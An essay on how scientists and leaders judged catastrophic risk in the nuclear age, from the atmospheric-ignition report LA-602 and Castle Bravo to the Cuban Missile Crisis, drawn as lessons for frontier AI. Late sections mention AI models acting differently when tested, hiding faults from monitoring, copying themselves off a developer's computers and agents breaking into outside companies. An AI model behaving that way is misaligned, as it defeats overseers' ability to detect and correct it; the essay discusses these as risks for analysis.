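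At Los Alamos, Emil Konopinski made more detailed calculations. He, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set them out in a secret report, LA-602, in August 1946, a year after Trinity. They compared how fast fusing nuclei heat the air with how fast the hot air loses energy through X-rays. Electrons in the hot air give off these X-rays, which carry energy away because air is transparent to them. A fire can spread only if the air gains energy faster than it loses it.

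Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so Konopinski and his colleagues assumed the worst: that any two nuclei that touched would fuse, and that all the energy would stay where the reaction released it. Even then, the energy losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin became uncomfortably small only at about 100 billion degrees, whereas a bomb heats the air to a few million. Heating enough air to 100 billion degrees would have required about 1,500 tonnes of bomb material to split completely and put all its energy into the air, compared with the one kilogram or so that split in the Trinity bomb.

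In their report, Konopinski and his colleagues still allowed for a remote possibility that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way (Kent, 2003, *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*). They called further work highly desirable because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. They also warned that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might do worldwide damage through shock and radioactive contamination.

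Physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee measured the reaction in the 1950s, using an accelerator built for the purpose. Nitrogen nuclei fused less readily than LA-602 had assumed, so the calculation was right, but the experiments that Oppenheimer and Compton had wanted in 1942 came years after the test they were meant to make safe. Wiescher and Langanke think that nobody could have called ignition impossible without such data, but Bethe was certain that it was impossible. His confidence seems justified, since the calculation's pessimistic assumptions largely made up for the missing measurements, but the project went ahead without a check that two of its leaders had considered necessary.

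### Compton's "three in a million"

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in the magazine American Weekly. She reported that he would have stopped the bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had proved greater than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is one ninth as large.

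Kent finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a number. LA-602 contains no probability of catastrophe and no results from which to derive one. Bethe wrote in the 1970s that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton, but in 2000 he told Kent, through an intermediary, that Compton had made up the figure and that it was far too large. He had also told Horgan that Compton never saw the calculations.

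Compton apparently never corrected the article, although it made him look as if he had gambled with humanity's future, so Kent infers that he probably did say what Buck reported. If so, the number is fair evidence of how much danger one of the project's leaders thought he could accept, though poor evidence of how dangerous Trinity was. The world had about 2.3 billion people in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone equals about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting people who would never be born.

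Kent objects to letting scientists with a stake in an experiment decide how much risk everyone else should bear. He wants people to agree on a risk limit beforehand, with advice from experts who have nothing to gain. Frontier AI developers mostly set their own limits, as Compton did, and several have since loosened them.

According to Buck, Compton also said it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, his enmity was below 1 even toward Nazi Germany, because he considered ending humanity worse than losing a race he badly wanted to win.

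### What Castle Bravo's designers missed

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The test, called Castle Bravo, released as much energy as 15 million tons of TNT. Its designers had expected 6 or 7 million tons, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*.

The bomb's fuel contained two kinds of lithium. The designers had counted on the lithium-6, which made up 40 percent of the lithium, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*. Most of the rest was lithium-7, which they hadn't expected to contribute much. In the explosion, neutrons turned the lithium-7 into helium and tritium, a form of hydrogen that releases a lot of energy when it fuses. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg point out in *Probing the Improbable* (2008) that the designers understood the underlying physics but had left this reaction out of their model. They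 were some of the world's best physicists, and they knew the stakes were high.

Ord and colleagues use the test to explain why nobody should take a tiny calculated risk at face value. Let *X* be a catastrophe and *A* the statement that the safety argument is sound. The true chance of catastrophe is:

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

A safety report gives only P(*X* | *A*), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose that chance is one in a billion, but the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument would mean a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. The total chance is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. One in a thousand isn't a high estimate of how often arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite a study suggesting that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent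 of papers if they all checked them as closely as the leading journals do.

A second, independent argument for safety helps because both arguments would have to be wrong for a catastrophe to happen. Bethe gave a second argument that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, in an article that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists posted online in 2020. Conditions in stars favour nuclear reactions more than conditions in the air or water around an explosion, yet even in stars the reactions are slow. The sun would need several million years to use up its carbon if other reactions didn't replace it.

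Castle Bravo's yield was less of a surprise than most accounts suggest. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, a history published by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, found that Los Alamos had also calculated a maximum yield, at the request of the scientists running the test. The best estimate was too low, but the maximum was about as large as the actual yield. The scientific commander, William Ogle, had kept aircraft far enough away for an even bigger explosion, which may have saved lives. That the pessimistic calculation held is somewhat reassuring about LA-602, whose calculations were also pessimistic.

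Radioactive fallout, however, reached inhabited atolls within hours and overexposed about 665 islanders. It also fell on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. Kunkle and Ristvet conclude that fallout would have reached the atolls even if the bomb had been as weak as expected, because the planners had underestimated how much debris would fall from the highest part of the cloud. Months earlier, scientists had made a fallout map by scaling up the pattern from a Nevada explosion more than ten thousand times smaller, and it showed the inhabited atolls well clear of danger. The planners put little trust in the map but had no reliable replacement. They had allowed for error in the yield, but that did not protect against errors in predicting where the fallout would land.

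### Racing a German bomb that didn't exist

Fear of a German bomb was reasonable at first. Chemists in Germany had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and the Nobel Prize winner Werner Heisenberg was working for the Nazis. But according to the Nuclear Museum, the Germans had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed. They continued their research but never built an industrial programme like the Manhattan Project.

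The Allies didn't know this. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, ordered an intelligence operation, the Alsos Mission, to find out how far the Germans had got. By November 1944, eight months before the Trinity test, its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, had concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and wasn't likely to have one in a reasonable time.

The physics magazine CERN Courier describes a race against the clock in 1944 to assemble the first atomic bombs, although Germany was close to defeat and everyone knew that Japan lacked the resources to build one. Few people in the laboratory questioned whether they should continue.

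Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, did question it. He had joined the project so that the Allies could deter Hitler from using a bomb. In an interview quoted in *Joseph Rotblat* (Underwood, 2009), he said he realised his fear of a German bomb was ungrounded as soon as he arrived in early 1944. He could see how much effort the bomb took, even for the Americans, whose resources the war had left almost intact.

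Two other things disturbed Rotblat. According to him, Groves said over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an American ally. Conversations with the physicist Niels Bohr also persuaded Rotblat that the bomb would probably lead to a nuclear arms race. He left before Christmas, once it was clear that the Germans had given up on building a bomb. The museum's introduction to *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview* calls him the only scientist to leave the project for moral reasons. He first explained his departure publicly four decades later, in *Leaving the bomb project* (1985).

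Those who stayed weren't necessarily indifferent, since the war with Japan was still going on and many hoped the bomb would end it. But the project had begun as a race against Germany, and it continued after Germany was no longer a competitor. Convincing evidence that China isn't trying to build superintelligence might have just as little effect on American developers, who would still have to satisfy customers and investors and compete with one another.

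### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed as an intercontinental missile. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In August 1958 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 a year or two later. The estimate was of what Soviet industry could build, but many politicians and journalists treated it as a forecast. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

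American U-2 spy planes had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1956 and hadn't found a large missile force. But they couldn't cover the whole country, so the missiles might have been somewhere else. President Dwight Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed, but he couldn't cite the photographs without revealing the secret flights. The flights ended in May 1960, when the Soviet Union shot down a U-2.

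That August, the United States recovered the first film from a Corona spy satellite. The mission covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. By September 1961, after further missions, American intelligence had cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. Later accounts put the true number at about four. The United States had dozens of intercontinental missiles by then, so the gap was in its favour.

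By then the belief had influenced what the country was building. After Sputnik, Eisenhower's government sped up its long-range missile programmes and offered shorter-range missiles to European allies as a stopgap. These included the Jupiters in Turkey that later complicated the Cuban Missile Crisis. In February 1961 Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no missile gap. The next month Kennedy nevertheless asked Congress to speed up the Polaris submarines and to double the capacity to produce Minuteman missiles. The country eventually deployed 1,000 Minutemen.

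The US government would have built many missiles even without the mistaken belief in a missile gap, because it wanted weapons that could survive a surprise attack, and the air force had asked for even more Minutemen. Nobody can say how many of the 1,000 were due to the mistake. But the government learned of the mistake before the air force had deployed any of them, and it didn't cancel the expansion. The Soviet Union then had a real gap to close, and it spent much of the 1960s closing it.

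In both cases, better intelligence corrected the belief about the rival, but the programme continued. Satellites could at least show how many missiles the Soviet Union had, while it would be much harder to establish how far a rival had got with AI.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The physicists could calculate the danger from theory. They knew that the air would ignite only if it gained energy faster than it lost it, and they could put limits on both rates before anyone had measured them. AI researchers have no such condition for loss of control. They can test how a system behaves and ask experts for their opinions, which are far more worrying than the Los Alamos calculations. The median answer in the 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers was a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad long-run result, roughly 17,000 times Compton's supposed limit. The survey wasn't about a single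 test, so the two numbers don't measure the same thing, but no plausible adjustment would bring them close together.

The warning from Ord and colleagues should therefore trouble people who are confident that the danger from AI is negligible more than those who already think it substantial. A hidden flaw in an argument makes a great difference to an estimate of one in a billion but hardly any to an estimate of 10 percent.

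A single government also controlled the Manhattan Project. If Bethe's calculation had come out the other way, Oppenheimer and Compton would have had to convince only a few superiors, and no other American laboratory could have gone ahead with the test. A frontier AI developer that finds a similar danger has to worry that several other companies may not believe it. State control made stopping possible, but the government didn't stop when the German threat disappeared, and during the missile gap its own intelligence estimates encouraged the race.

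Finally, the bomb exploded only when people detonated it, and Trinity showed almost immediately that an explosion of that size wouldn't ignite the air. Wiescher and Langanke note that the worry returned as bombs grew larger, up to the Soviet Union's 50-megaton test in 1961, but the same physics applied to all of them. A new AI model, by contrast, may have abilities and goals that the previous one lacked, and it may do harm only after months of good behaviour. Frontier models can also often tell when they are being tested, so unlike nitrogen, they may behave differently when studied.

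## How was the Cuban Missile Crisis kept from nuclear war?

By October 1962 the United States had about 177 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union between 20 and 44. This imbalance was one reason Khrushchev decided to put shorter-range missiles in Cuba, close enough to hit American cities. He also wanted to protect Cuba's communist government, which the United States had tried to overthrow in April 1961 by landing an army of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs. And he resented the American Jupiter missiles in Turkey, near the Soviet border.

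Historians usually date the crisis from 16 October 1962, when Kennedy learned of the missiles, to 28 October, when Khrushchev agreed to remove them. *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later* (Bernstein, 2012) estimates that the United States had about 27,000 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union about 3,000. Neither leader wanted to use them, but both took risks that could have led to war, and some of their subordinates had access to nuclear weapons and only minutes to think.

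### Air strike or blockade

An American U-2 photographed the launch sites on 14 October. Khrushchev didn't know the Americans had found them, so Kennedy was able to discuss the pictures in secret for six days after seeing them, with a group of advisers called the ExComm.

At first most of the group favoured an air strike. Many of the missiles weren't ready to fire, so it would have been a preventive attack, one made to stop a rival from gaining an advantage it does not yet have. But the air force couldn't promise to destroy all the missiles, and the bombs would have killed Soviet soldiers. Khrushchev might then have felt obliged to retaliate, perhaps against West Berlin. The president's brother Robert, the attorney general, compared a surprise attack to Pearl Harbor.

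Over several days most of Kennedy's advisers moved towards a naval blockade, which he called a "quarantine" because a blockade is legally an act of war. It would stop further deliveries but wouldn't remove the missiles already in Cuba. Its great advantage was that it let Kennedy hold off on an air strike, which he couldn't undo, without ruling one out. The joint chiefs of staff, who headed the armed forces, kept pressing for stronger action. Kennedy had reason to resist, because they had advised him badly before the Bay of Pigs, as Michigan Public (2022) recounts. That December he said he probably wouldn't have chosen as prudently if he had had to act within the first 24 hours.

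Kennedy might have been more prudent still to try private diplomacy first, as Charles Bohlen, a former ambassador to Moscow, recommended to him in writing on 18 October. If that failed, the United States could still turn to force, but after a public confrontation neither leader could easily back down. Bernstein finds it hard to explain why the ExComm dismissed this option so quickly. Kennedy and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, didn't think the missiles greatly increased the military danger, but Kennedy had publicly warned the Soviet Union not to put them in Cuba. He told the ExComm on the first day that he should have said "we don't care", but that doing nothing after such a warning would increase the risks.

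Kennedy revealed the missiles on television on 22 October and announced the blockade, which began two days later. Khrushchev ordered most of the ships carrying weapons to turn back while they were still hundreds of miles from the American line, so the two sides were not as close to a clash as Kennedy's secretary of state, Dean Rusk, suggested when he famously described them as "eyeball-to-eyeball" until the other one blinked. Kennedy let a Soviet oil tanker through, which put off a clash at sea and gave Khrushchev more time to decide.

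### Two letters and a secret bargain

On 26 October Khrushchev sent Kennedy a long, emotional private letter. He suggested that the Soviet Union could remove its missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next morning Moscow radio broadcast a second letter, which also demanded that the United States remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey.

Kennedy thought most people would consider this a fair trade. The Jupiters were obsolete, and he didn't want to explain afterwards that he had gone to war over them. Many of his advisers objected that America's allies would feel betrayed. Llewellyn Thompson, another former ambassador to Moscow, knew Khrushchev personally and thought he might still settle for the first offer if he could tell his own side that he had saved Cuba from invasion.

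Kennedy used both approaches. He replied publicly to the first letter, offering the promise not to invade, and that evening sent his brother Robert to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that the 15 Jupiters would leave Turkey within a few months, provided that the Soviets kept the arrangement secret. Only about half of the president's top advisers knew of it. According to Rusk, Kennedy had also prepared a way for the United Nations to propose the trade openly if the private offer failed.

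Khrushchev wanted to settle quickly, partly because Fidel Castro, the Cuban leader, had alarmed him by urging him to use nuclear weapons first if the Americans invaded. On 28 October he accepted the public terms over the radio, the quickest way to reach Washington. Some historians think he had decided to withdraw before he read Dobrynin's report. If so, the secret concession made the settlement easier to accept but did not cause it. Haas (2023) credits both leaders with resisting their hardliners and compromising.

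The bargain remained secret for about 25 years. Kennedy's admirers told the story as a victory for toughness, and his successor, Lyndon Johnson, never learned that Kennedy had traded away the Jupiters. Bernstein wonders whether Johnson would have negotiated more willingly over Vietnam if he had known. Private bargaining helped end the crisis, but because it was kept secret, later leaders may have wrongly concluded that toughness alone had worked.

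### The most dangerous day

While Kennedy was considering the second letter on 27 October, a Soviet missile shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot, Rudolf Anderson. Two Soviet generals in Cuba had given the order on their own authority, according to a newspaper report on the website of the National Security Archive (2022), a research group that collects declassified documents, but the joint chiefs assumed that Moscow had deliberately escalated. The ExComm had agreed earlier that week to bomb an anti-aircraft site if a U-2 was shot down. Kennedy held off, which gave his brother time to see Dobrynin that evening.

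A second U-2 had strayed over Siberia the same day. Its pilot, Charles Maultsby, had been collecting air samples near the North Pole to detect Soviet nuclear tests, a routine mission that nobody had thought to cancel. His compass didn't work well so close to the pole, and the northern lights kept him from steering by the stars. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American F-102 fighters took off from Alaska to protect him.

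The F-102s carried nuclear-armed missiles, as was standard at that level of alert, although the commanders who sent them apparently didn't know this. Each pilot flew alone and could physically have fired without anyone else's consent. The two groups of fighters never met, and Maultsby glided back to Alaska after running out of fuel. Khrushchev complained to Kennedy the next day that the Soviet Union could easily have mistaken Maultsby's plane for a nuclear bomber.

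That night, American warships forced a Soviet submarine called B-59 to surface in the Atlantic. It was one of four that had left northern Russia on 1 October, each with one nuclear torpedo. The captains had oral instructions to use it if the Americans attacked them and breached the hull, according to the National Security Archive (2012). The Americans didn't know that the submarines had nuclear weapons.

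The American navy had announced that four or five harmless underwater explosions would be the signal for submarines to surface. Washington sent the procedure to the Soviet foreign ministry, but the submarine commanders later said they never received it. Peace News writes that the message did reach the submarine B-59 before it dived on 25 October. Even a captain who knew the signal might have struggled to recognise it, because sailors on the American destroyer Beale, annoyed at having to use practice charges, packed hand grenades into cardboard tubes so that they would explode near the hull.

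The crew of B-59 had been underwater for most of two days, with little drinking water and far too much carbon dioxide in the air. The engine compartment reached about 65°C. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, couldn't contact Moscow and didn't know whether a war had started.

### Did Vasily Arkhipov save the world?

In the best-known account, Savitsky thought the explosions were an attack and ordered his crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. He needed two other officers to agree. The political officer did, but Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, refused and persuaded Savitsky to surface. This version comes mainly from Vadim Orlov, who led the radio interception team on board. National Geographic's *You and Almost Everyone You Know Owe Your Life to This Man* (2016) calls the exact details controversial.

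The National Security Archive (2022) has since published a different version, in which the danger came after B-59 surfaced. American aircraft flew low over the submarine with searchlights and fired beside it. Savitsky, blinded and convinced that the war had begun, called for an emergency dive and for the nuclear torpedo. Savitsky couldn't get below at once because a signals officer with a lamp was blocking the narrow hatch. Arkhipov, still on the bridge, saw that the Americans were signalling and called him back. Savitsky's order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

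That version relies heavily on a 2012 interview with Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine. Two officers who were on board, Anatoly Leonenko and Viktor Mikhailov, also remembered that Savitsky had called for the torpedo, but neither saw what happened on the bridge. The historian Serhii Plokhy combines the accounts, so that Savitsky nearly fires twice, once under water and once on the surface. According to a review of his book *Nuclear Folly* in *The American Scholar*, the world would then owe its survival partly to a clumsy sailor and a polite American captain, who signalled an apology for the aircraft.

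Arkhipov spoke publicly about that night only once, at a conference in Moscow in 1997. He described the lights and gunfire and said a captain in that position could have dived by instinct and taken the incident for war. He didn't mention stopping anyone. He was angry that a journalist had revealed the story, so he may have been protecting Savitsky and the navy's reputation.

No known document from 1962 confirms the incident. A draft report that the submarine commanders prepared that December leaves it out, and the historian Sergey Radchenko notes that the documents Russia declassified in 2022 don't mention it either. These omissions are weak evidence against the story, because officers who had nearly started a nuclear war were unlikely to tell their superiors. Engelsberg Ideas' *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis* calls the evidence "contradictory oral history" and agrees with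 a historian who thought the chance that Savitsky's actions would start a nuclear war was exceedingly small.

Several witnesses agree that Savitsky believed he was under attack and called for the torpedo. It is less certain that it was Arkhipov who stopped him, and the vote among three officers is the least well-supported part of the story. A launch would not have made a wider nuclear war inevitable, since Kennedy would still have had to decide how to respond to the loss of American ships, though his generals were already asking to attack Cuba.

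### False warnings and undetected warheads

The political scientist Scott Sagan searched American military records for similar dangers and published his findings in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The table gives three of his cases. Craig's *Testing Organisation Man* retells the first and third. Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) discusses the missile test, and Aspects of History's *Nuclear Near Misses* identifies the radar station.

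| Date | What happened | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| 25 October | A guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder climbing a fence. The sabotage alarm set off the wrong signal at an airbase in Wisconsin, and pilots ran to their aircraft thinking war had begun. | An officer drove onto the runway to stop them. The intruder was a bear. |
| 26 October | The air force launched a missile from California on a test planned before the crisis, while other missiles at the base were on alert for war. | The Soviet Union didn't react. |
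| 28 October | Radar operators in Moorestown, New Jersey, reported a missile from Cuba heading for Florida. Someone had inserted a training tape of an attack just as a satellite came into view. | No explosion followed, and the operators found the mistake. |

The operators in New Jersey had only minutes to interpret what they saw. The people with the most time, Kennedy and Khrushchev, also had the most information, though far from all of it. (A Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, faced a comparable false alarm in 1983.)

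Kennedy did not know that Soviet nuclear warheads were in Cuba, and knowing might have changed the whole debate. The warheads arrived on 4 October and stayed until 1 December, and American intelligence never detected them there, according to the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022). Some were for short-range tactical weapons that the Soviet troops could have used against an invading army. The joint chiefs recommended an invasion without knowing about the warheads.

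*The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* describes how Washington learned of the tactical weapons only decades later, at conferences where veterans of the crisis from several countries compared memories and documents. During the crisis, Moscow forbade its commander in Cuba to use the weapons without its permission. But Moscow relied on him and his officers to obey, and on the day it gave the order, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down a U-2 without asking Moscow.

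### Human judgement on both sides of the account

People helped prevent a war by refusing to do what the situation seemed to demand. Kennedy refused to bomb Cuba after Anderson's death, and Arkhipov may have kept Savitsky from mistaking a warning for an attack. John Bordne, an American veteran, gives a more dramatic but more doubtful example. He says that crews on the Japanese island of Okinawa received a valid order to launch 32 nuclear missiles and held back because the order made no sense to them. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *The Okinawa missiles of October* relies largely on his account.

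The same human qualities also produced the danger. On the first day of the crisis, both Kennedy brothers wanted new sabotage missions against Cuba, apparently without realising that the Cubans and Soviets might mistake them for the start of an invasion. Soviet planners had wrongly expected palm trees to hide the missiles, according to documents discussed on the history website Bunk. The sailors with the grenades wanted to frighten a submarine crew, and none of them knew how that crew might respond.

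The ExComm also did a poor job of trying to understand Khrushchev. Bernstein finds that its members hardly considered whether he wanted to protect Cuba, catch up in missiles or respond to the Jupiters. Kennedy at one point compared the Soviet deployment to putting American missiles in Turkey, apparently forgetting that he had already done so. Thompson's insight on 27 October was valuable partly because such insight was rare. McNamara later concluded that leaders need to see a conflict as their opponent sees it.

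Kennedy's aide Arthur Schlesinger called the president's handling of the crisis "matchlessly calibrated", a judgement that the Cold War International History Project (2024) lists among the old myths. According to an account from the U.S. Institute of Peace, Kennedy was "only dimly aware" of much that was happening elsewhere. He could set the blockade's purpose but couldn't supervise every aircraft, missile test and destroyer.

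Leaders had to delegate some authority to fire. A submarine that has to surface and ask Moscow before firing may be useless in a war, and a commander who has to wait for a distant leader's permission may lose his weapons before it arrives. But each additional officer who can fire alone increases the risk that someone will misread a signal and launch by mistake. Measures that make a weapon more likely to work when a leader wants it often also make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely.

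### Why careful organisations still have accidents

Sagan used the crisis to compare two theories of how organisations handle dangerous technology. One, from Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), depends on two properties of a system. A system is complex if its parts can affect one another in ways its designers didn't foresee and its operators can't easily see. It is tightly coupled if one event leads to the next so quickly that people have little chance to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, and a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled, so Perrow expected serious accidents there sooner or later, however careful the staff were.

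An extra safety device can make things worse, because it adds another part that may interact with the rest. The alarm in Duluth, meant to protect the base from saboteurs, and the tape in New Jersey, meant to prepare the operators for a real attack, each contributed to a false report of war.

The rival theory, called high-reliability theory, holds that good organisation can almost eliminate such accidents. Leaders have to make safety a priority, pay for backup systems, train people well enough to act on their own, and learn from mistakes. In *The Limits of Safety*, a review of Sagan's book for a medical journal, Purcell thought hospitals could learn from the same comparison.

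Sagan expected nuclear forces to be an unusually hard test for Perrow's theory. Nobody wanted an accidental war, the armed forces had plenty of money, and their staff were disciplined and highly trained. If dangerous errors kept occurring even there, organisations with fewer advantages were unlikely to avoid them. Sagan also found that people hide errors to escape blame, which keeps their organisations from learning. The Soviet submarine commanders fit this pattern, since they tried to suppress the story of B-59 for almost 40 years.

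A supporter of high-reliability theory could answer that none of the errors led to a nuclear explosion. The officer who stopped the pilots in Wisconsin did what a well-trained person with some freedom to act should do, so his intervention can count as a success of the system. Sagan's reply, as Craig explains it, is that the safeguards often failed and war was avoided because of individual common sense, events outside the organisation and luck. The two sides therefore disagree partly about whether common sense is part of the system. However, neither side could count the Soviet reaction to Maultsby's flight as an American safeguard.

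Decades without a nuclear war can't settle the matter either, because Perrow's theory predicts that accidents will happen eventually, but not when. If an accident did cause a nuclear war, it would support his theory, but there might be nobody left to record it.

### Deterrence or luck?

Deterrence means discouraging an attack by making the attacker fear the response. Those who credit it with preventing nuclear war point out that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 and that nuclear powers have rarely fought each other with ordinary weapons. In November 1945, the economist Jacob Viner predicted that fear of nuclear war might make leaders determined to avoid one (*Just Like Yesterday*, 2023). Kennedy and Khrushchev behaved that way in October 1962. Tertrais (2017) argues in *“On the brink”—really?* that the people in charge of nuclear weapons have nearly always been prudent and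 that most famous close calls weren't very close.

Pelopidas, in *Too Close for Comfort*, sees the same record as evidence of luck. Plokhy, in *A nuclear crisis is closer than you think*, credits "sheer luck" more than diplomacy for the world's survival in 1962. Weiner (2023) describes a common assumption that deterrence "fails safe", meaning that people and machines will tend not to fire when something goes wrong. If the near-accidents ended well only by coincidence, that assumption is false.

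The peaceful ending gives surprisingly little help in choosing between these views. Kennedy is said to have put the chance of war at between one in three and even. Suppose someone considers two possibilities equally likely beforehand: that a crisis like this carries a 1 percent risk of nuclear war, or that it carries a 33 percent risk. A peaceful outcome has a probability of 99 percent in the first case and 67 percent in the second. After seeing one, that person should believe in the safer possibility with a probability of:

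0.99/(0.99 + 0.67) ≈ 60 percent

One lucky or skilful escape thus raises it only from 50 to 60 percent. The number of crises matters much more. If each crisis carried a 10 percent risk of nuclear war, ten would bring the total risk to about 65 percent. Craig similarly concludes from Sagan's work that accidents are likely to cause a nuclear war eventually, even though they didn't in 1962.

Deterrence and luck could also have prevented different things. Fear of retaliation explains well why Kennedy and Khrushchev didn't choose a nuclear war. It can also explain some of the caution among their subordinates, since a submarine officer knows what a nuclear torpedo might start. But fear doesn't prevent accidents such as a compass failing or a bear climbing a fence, and on B-59 Savitsky was dangerous because he feared that war had already begun. Arms Control Wonk's *Why No Mushroom Clouds?* (2019)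 gives deterrence some of the credit but warns against relying on it alone. The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* argues that nobody really knows why a thermonuclear war has never happened.

### What changed afterwards

McNamara concluded that governments can't manage such crises and must avoid them. The American and Soviet governments became more careful about confronting each other and tried to make the next crisis easier to handle.

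Khrushchev's letter of 26 October took around half a day to reach Kennedy in full, because embassy staff had to translate, encode and transmit it. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow, and it began working that August. The hotline connected teleprinters rather than telephones, because written messages gave translators time to work and made it less likely that a leader would say something rash. The hotline is a precedent for the AI incident channel that the United States and China agreed to open in 2026.

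The hotline would have helped Kennedy and Khrushchev bargain, but it couldn't have reached Savitsky, the Soviet submarine captain. The United States made wider use of permissive action links, locks that open only with a code, to control nuclear weapons held by distant officers. Kennedy had approved them for nuclear weapons in Europe a few months before the crisis. The American navy didn't fit them to its submarine missiles, partly because a submarine might lose contact with its commanders in a war.

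In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, had called in 1954 for a halt to testing, and many countries without nuclear weapons had supported him. Duck of Minerva's *Reframing the Cuban Missile Crisis in (Postcolonial) Time and Space* (2022) argues that the nuclear powers weren't keen on such a treaty until the missile crisis made it possible, and even necessary, to sign one quickly.

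The treaty didn't limit how many weapons either country could build. Soviet leaders had disliked bargaining from a position of weakness, and by about 1970 they had caught up with the United States in intercontinental missiles.

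## Could human decision-makers stop an AI crisis in the same way?

Kennedy and Khrushchev settled the missile crisis by bargaining. Each could give something the other wanted, and each commanded most of the weapons that frightened the other. Two governments could bargain in much the same way if one feared that the other was about to build superintelligence. But if a company lost control of its own system in a laboratory accident, there might be nobody to bargain with.

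### How the situations compare

| | Cuban Missile Crisis | Crisis between states over AI | Accident inside a laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | Thirteen days for the leaders, minutes for some officers | Perhaps months while a rival trains a system, minutes during a cyberattack | Months if the fault develops slowly, minutes if the system acts quickly |
| Is the danger visible? | Photographs showed the launch sites but not the warheads | Satellites can see data centres but not what runs in them | Only if monitoring catches it, and the system might hide it |
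| Who has to agree? | Two governments, with Cuba objecting | At least two governments, and the companies building the systems | One developer, unless copies have left its computers |
| Who can order a stop? | Kennedy and Khrushchev, although some officers could fire alone | Heads of government, if the law lets them halt a private project | Managers, or perhaps an engineer on duty |
| Can people reverse the steps? | Ships could take the missiles home, but nobody could undo an air strike | A pause can end at any time, but nobody can undo an attack or call back a stolen model | The developer can restore an earlier version while it controls every copy |
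| Can the dangerous thing act by itself? | No, somebody had to fire it | Yes, if either side uses AI agents | Yes |

Training a frontier model takes weeks or months, and building the data centre takes longer, so two governments could have much more time to talk than Kennedy and Khrushchev had. But they might not know when talks were urgent. American analysts could judge from photographs how soon the launch sites in Cuba would be ready, whereas a data centre looks the same from above whether its computers are answering customers or training a dangerous system.

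Authority would also be more scattered. Khrushchev could order his missiles withdrawn, but an American president who promised to halt a company's training run would need the legal power to do it and enough technical help to check that the company had complied.

An AI accident in a laboratory should be easier to end than the Cuban missile crisis if the developer catches it early, because the developer needs nobody's consent to turn off its own computers. Once the system has copied itself elsewhere, ending the accident could be harder than ending the Cuban crisis was. Kennedy could offer to remove the American missiles in Turkey because Khrushchev had asked for it. People might not know what goals a misaligned system had, and they would have little reason to trust its promises.

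### An accident that looks like an attack

A laboratory accident could also start a crisis between states. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche considers what would happen if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, much as OpenAI's agents broke into outside companies in 2026. He says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that the intrusion wasn't a deliberate attack.

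China and the US agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, which is meant for such cases. They also agreed to speed up their work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The investor Stephen Wu points out that much depends on whether the agreement defines an "incident" and on who staffs the channel on each side.

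The government making the call may not know the facts either. Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese power company, an American official could have called Beijing during those four days and sincerely but wrongly denied that any American system was involved.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In their 2025 essay *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a way for states to keep one another from racing. A state that built a superintelligence might use it to dominate the others, or might lose control of it and harm everyone. Other states would have reason to sabotage the project in either case, and fear of sabotage could keep any state from trying. The essay calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff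 in which neither superpower could attack the other without suffering a devastating counterattack.

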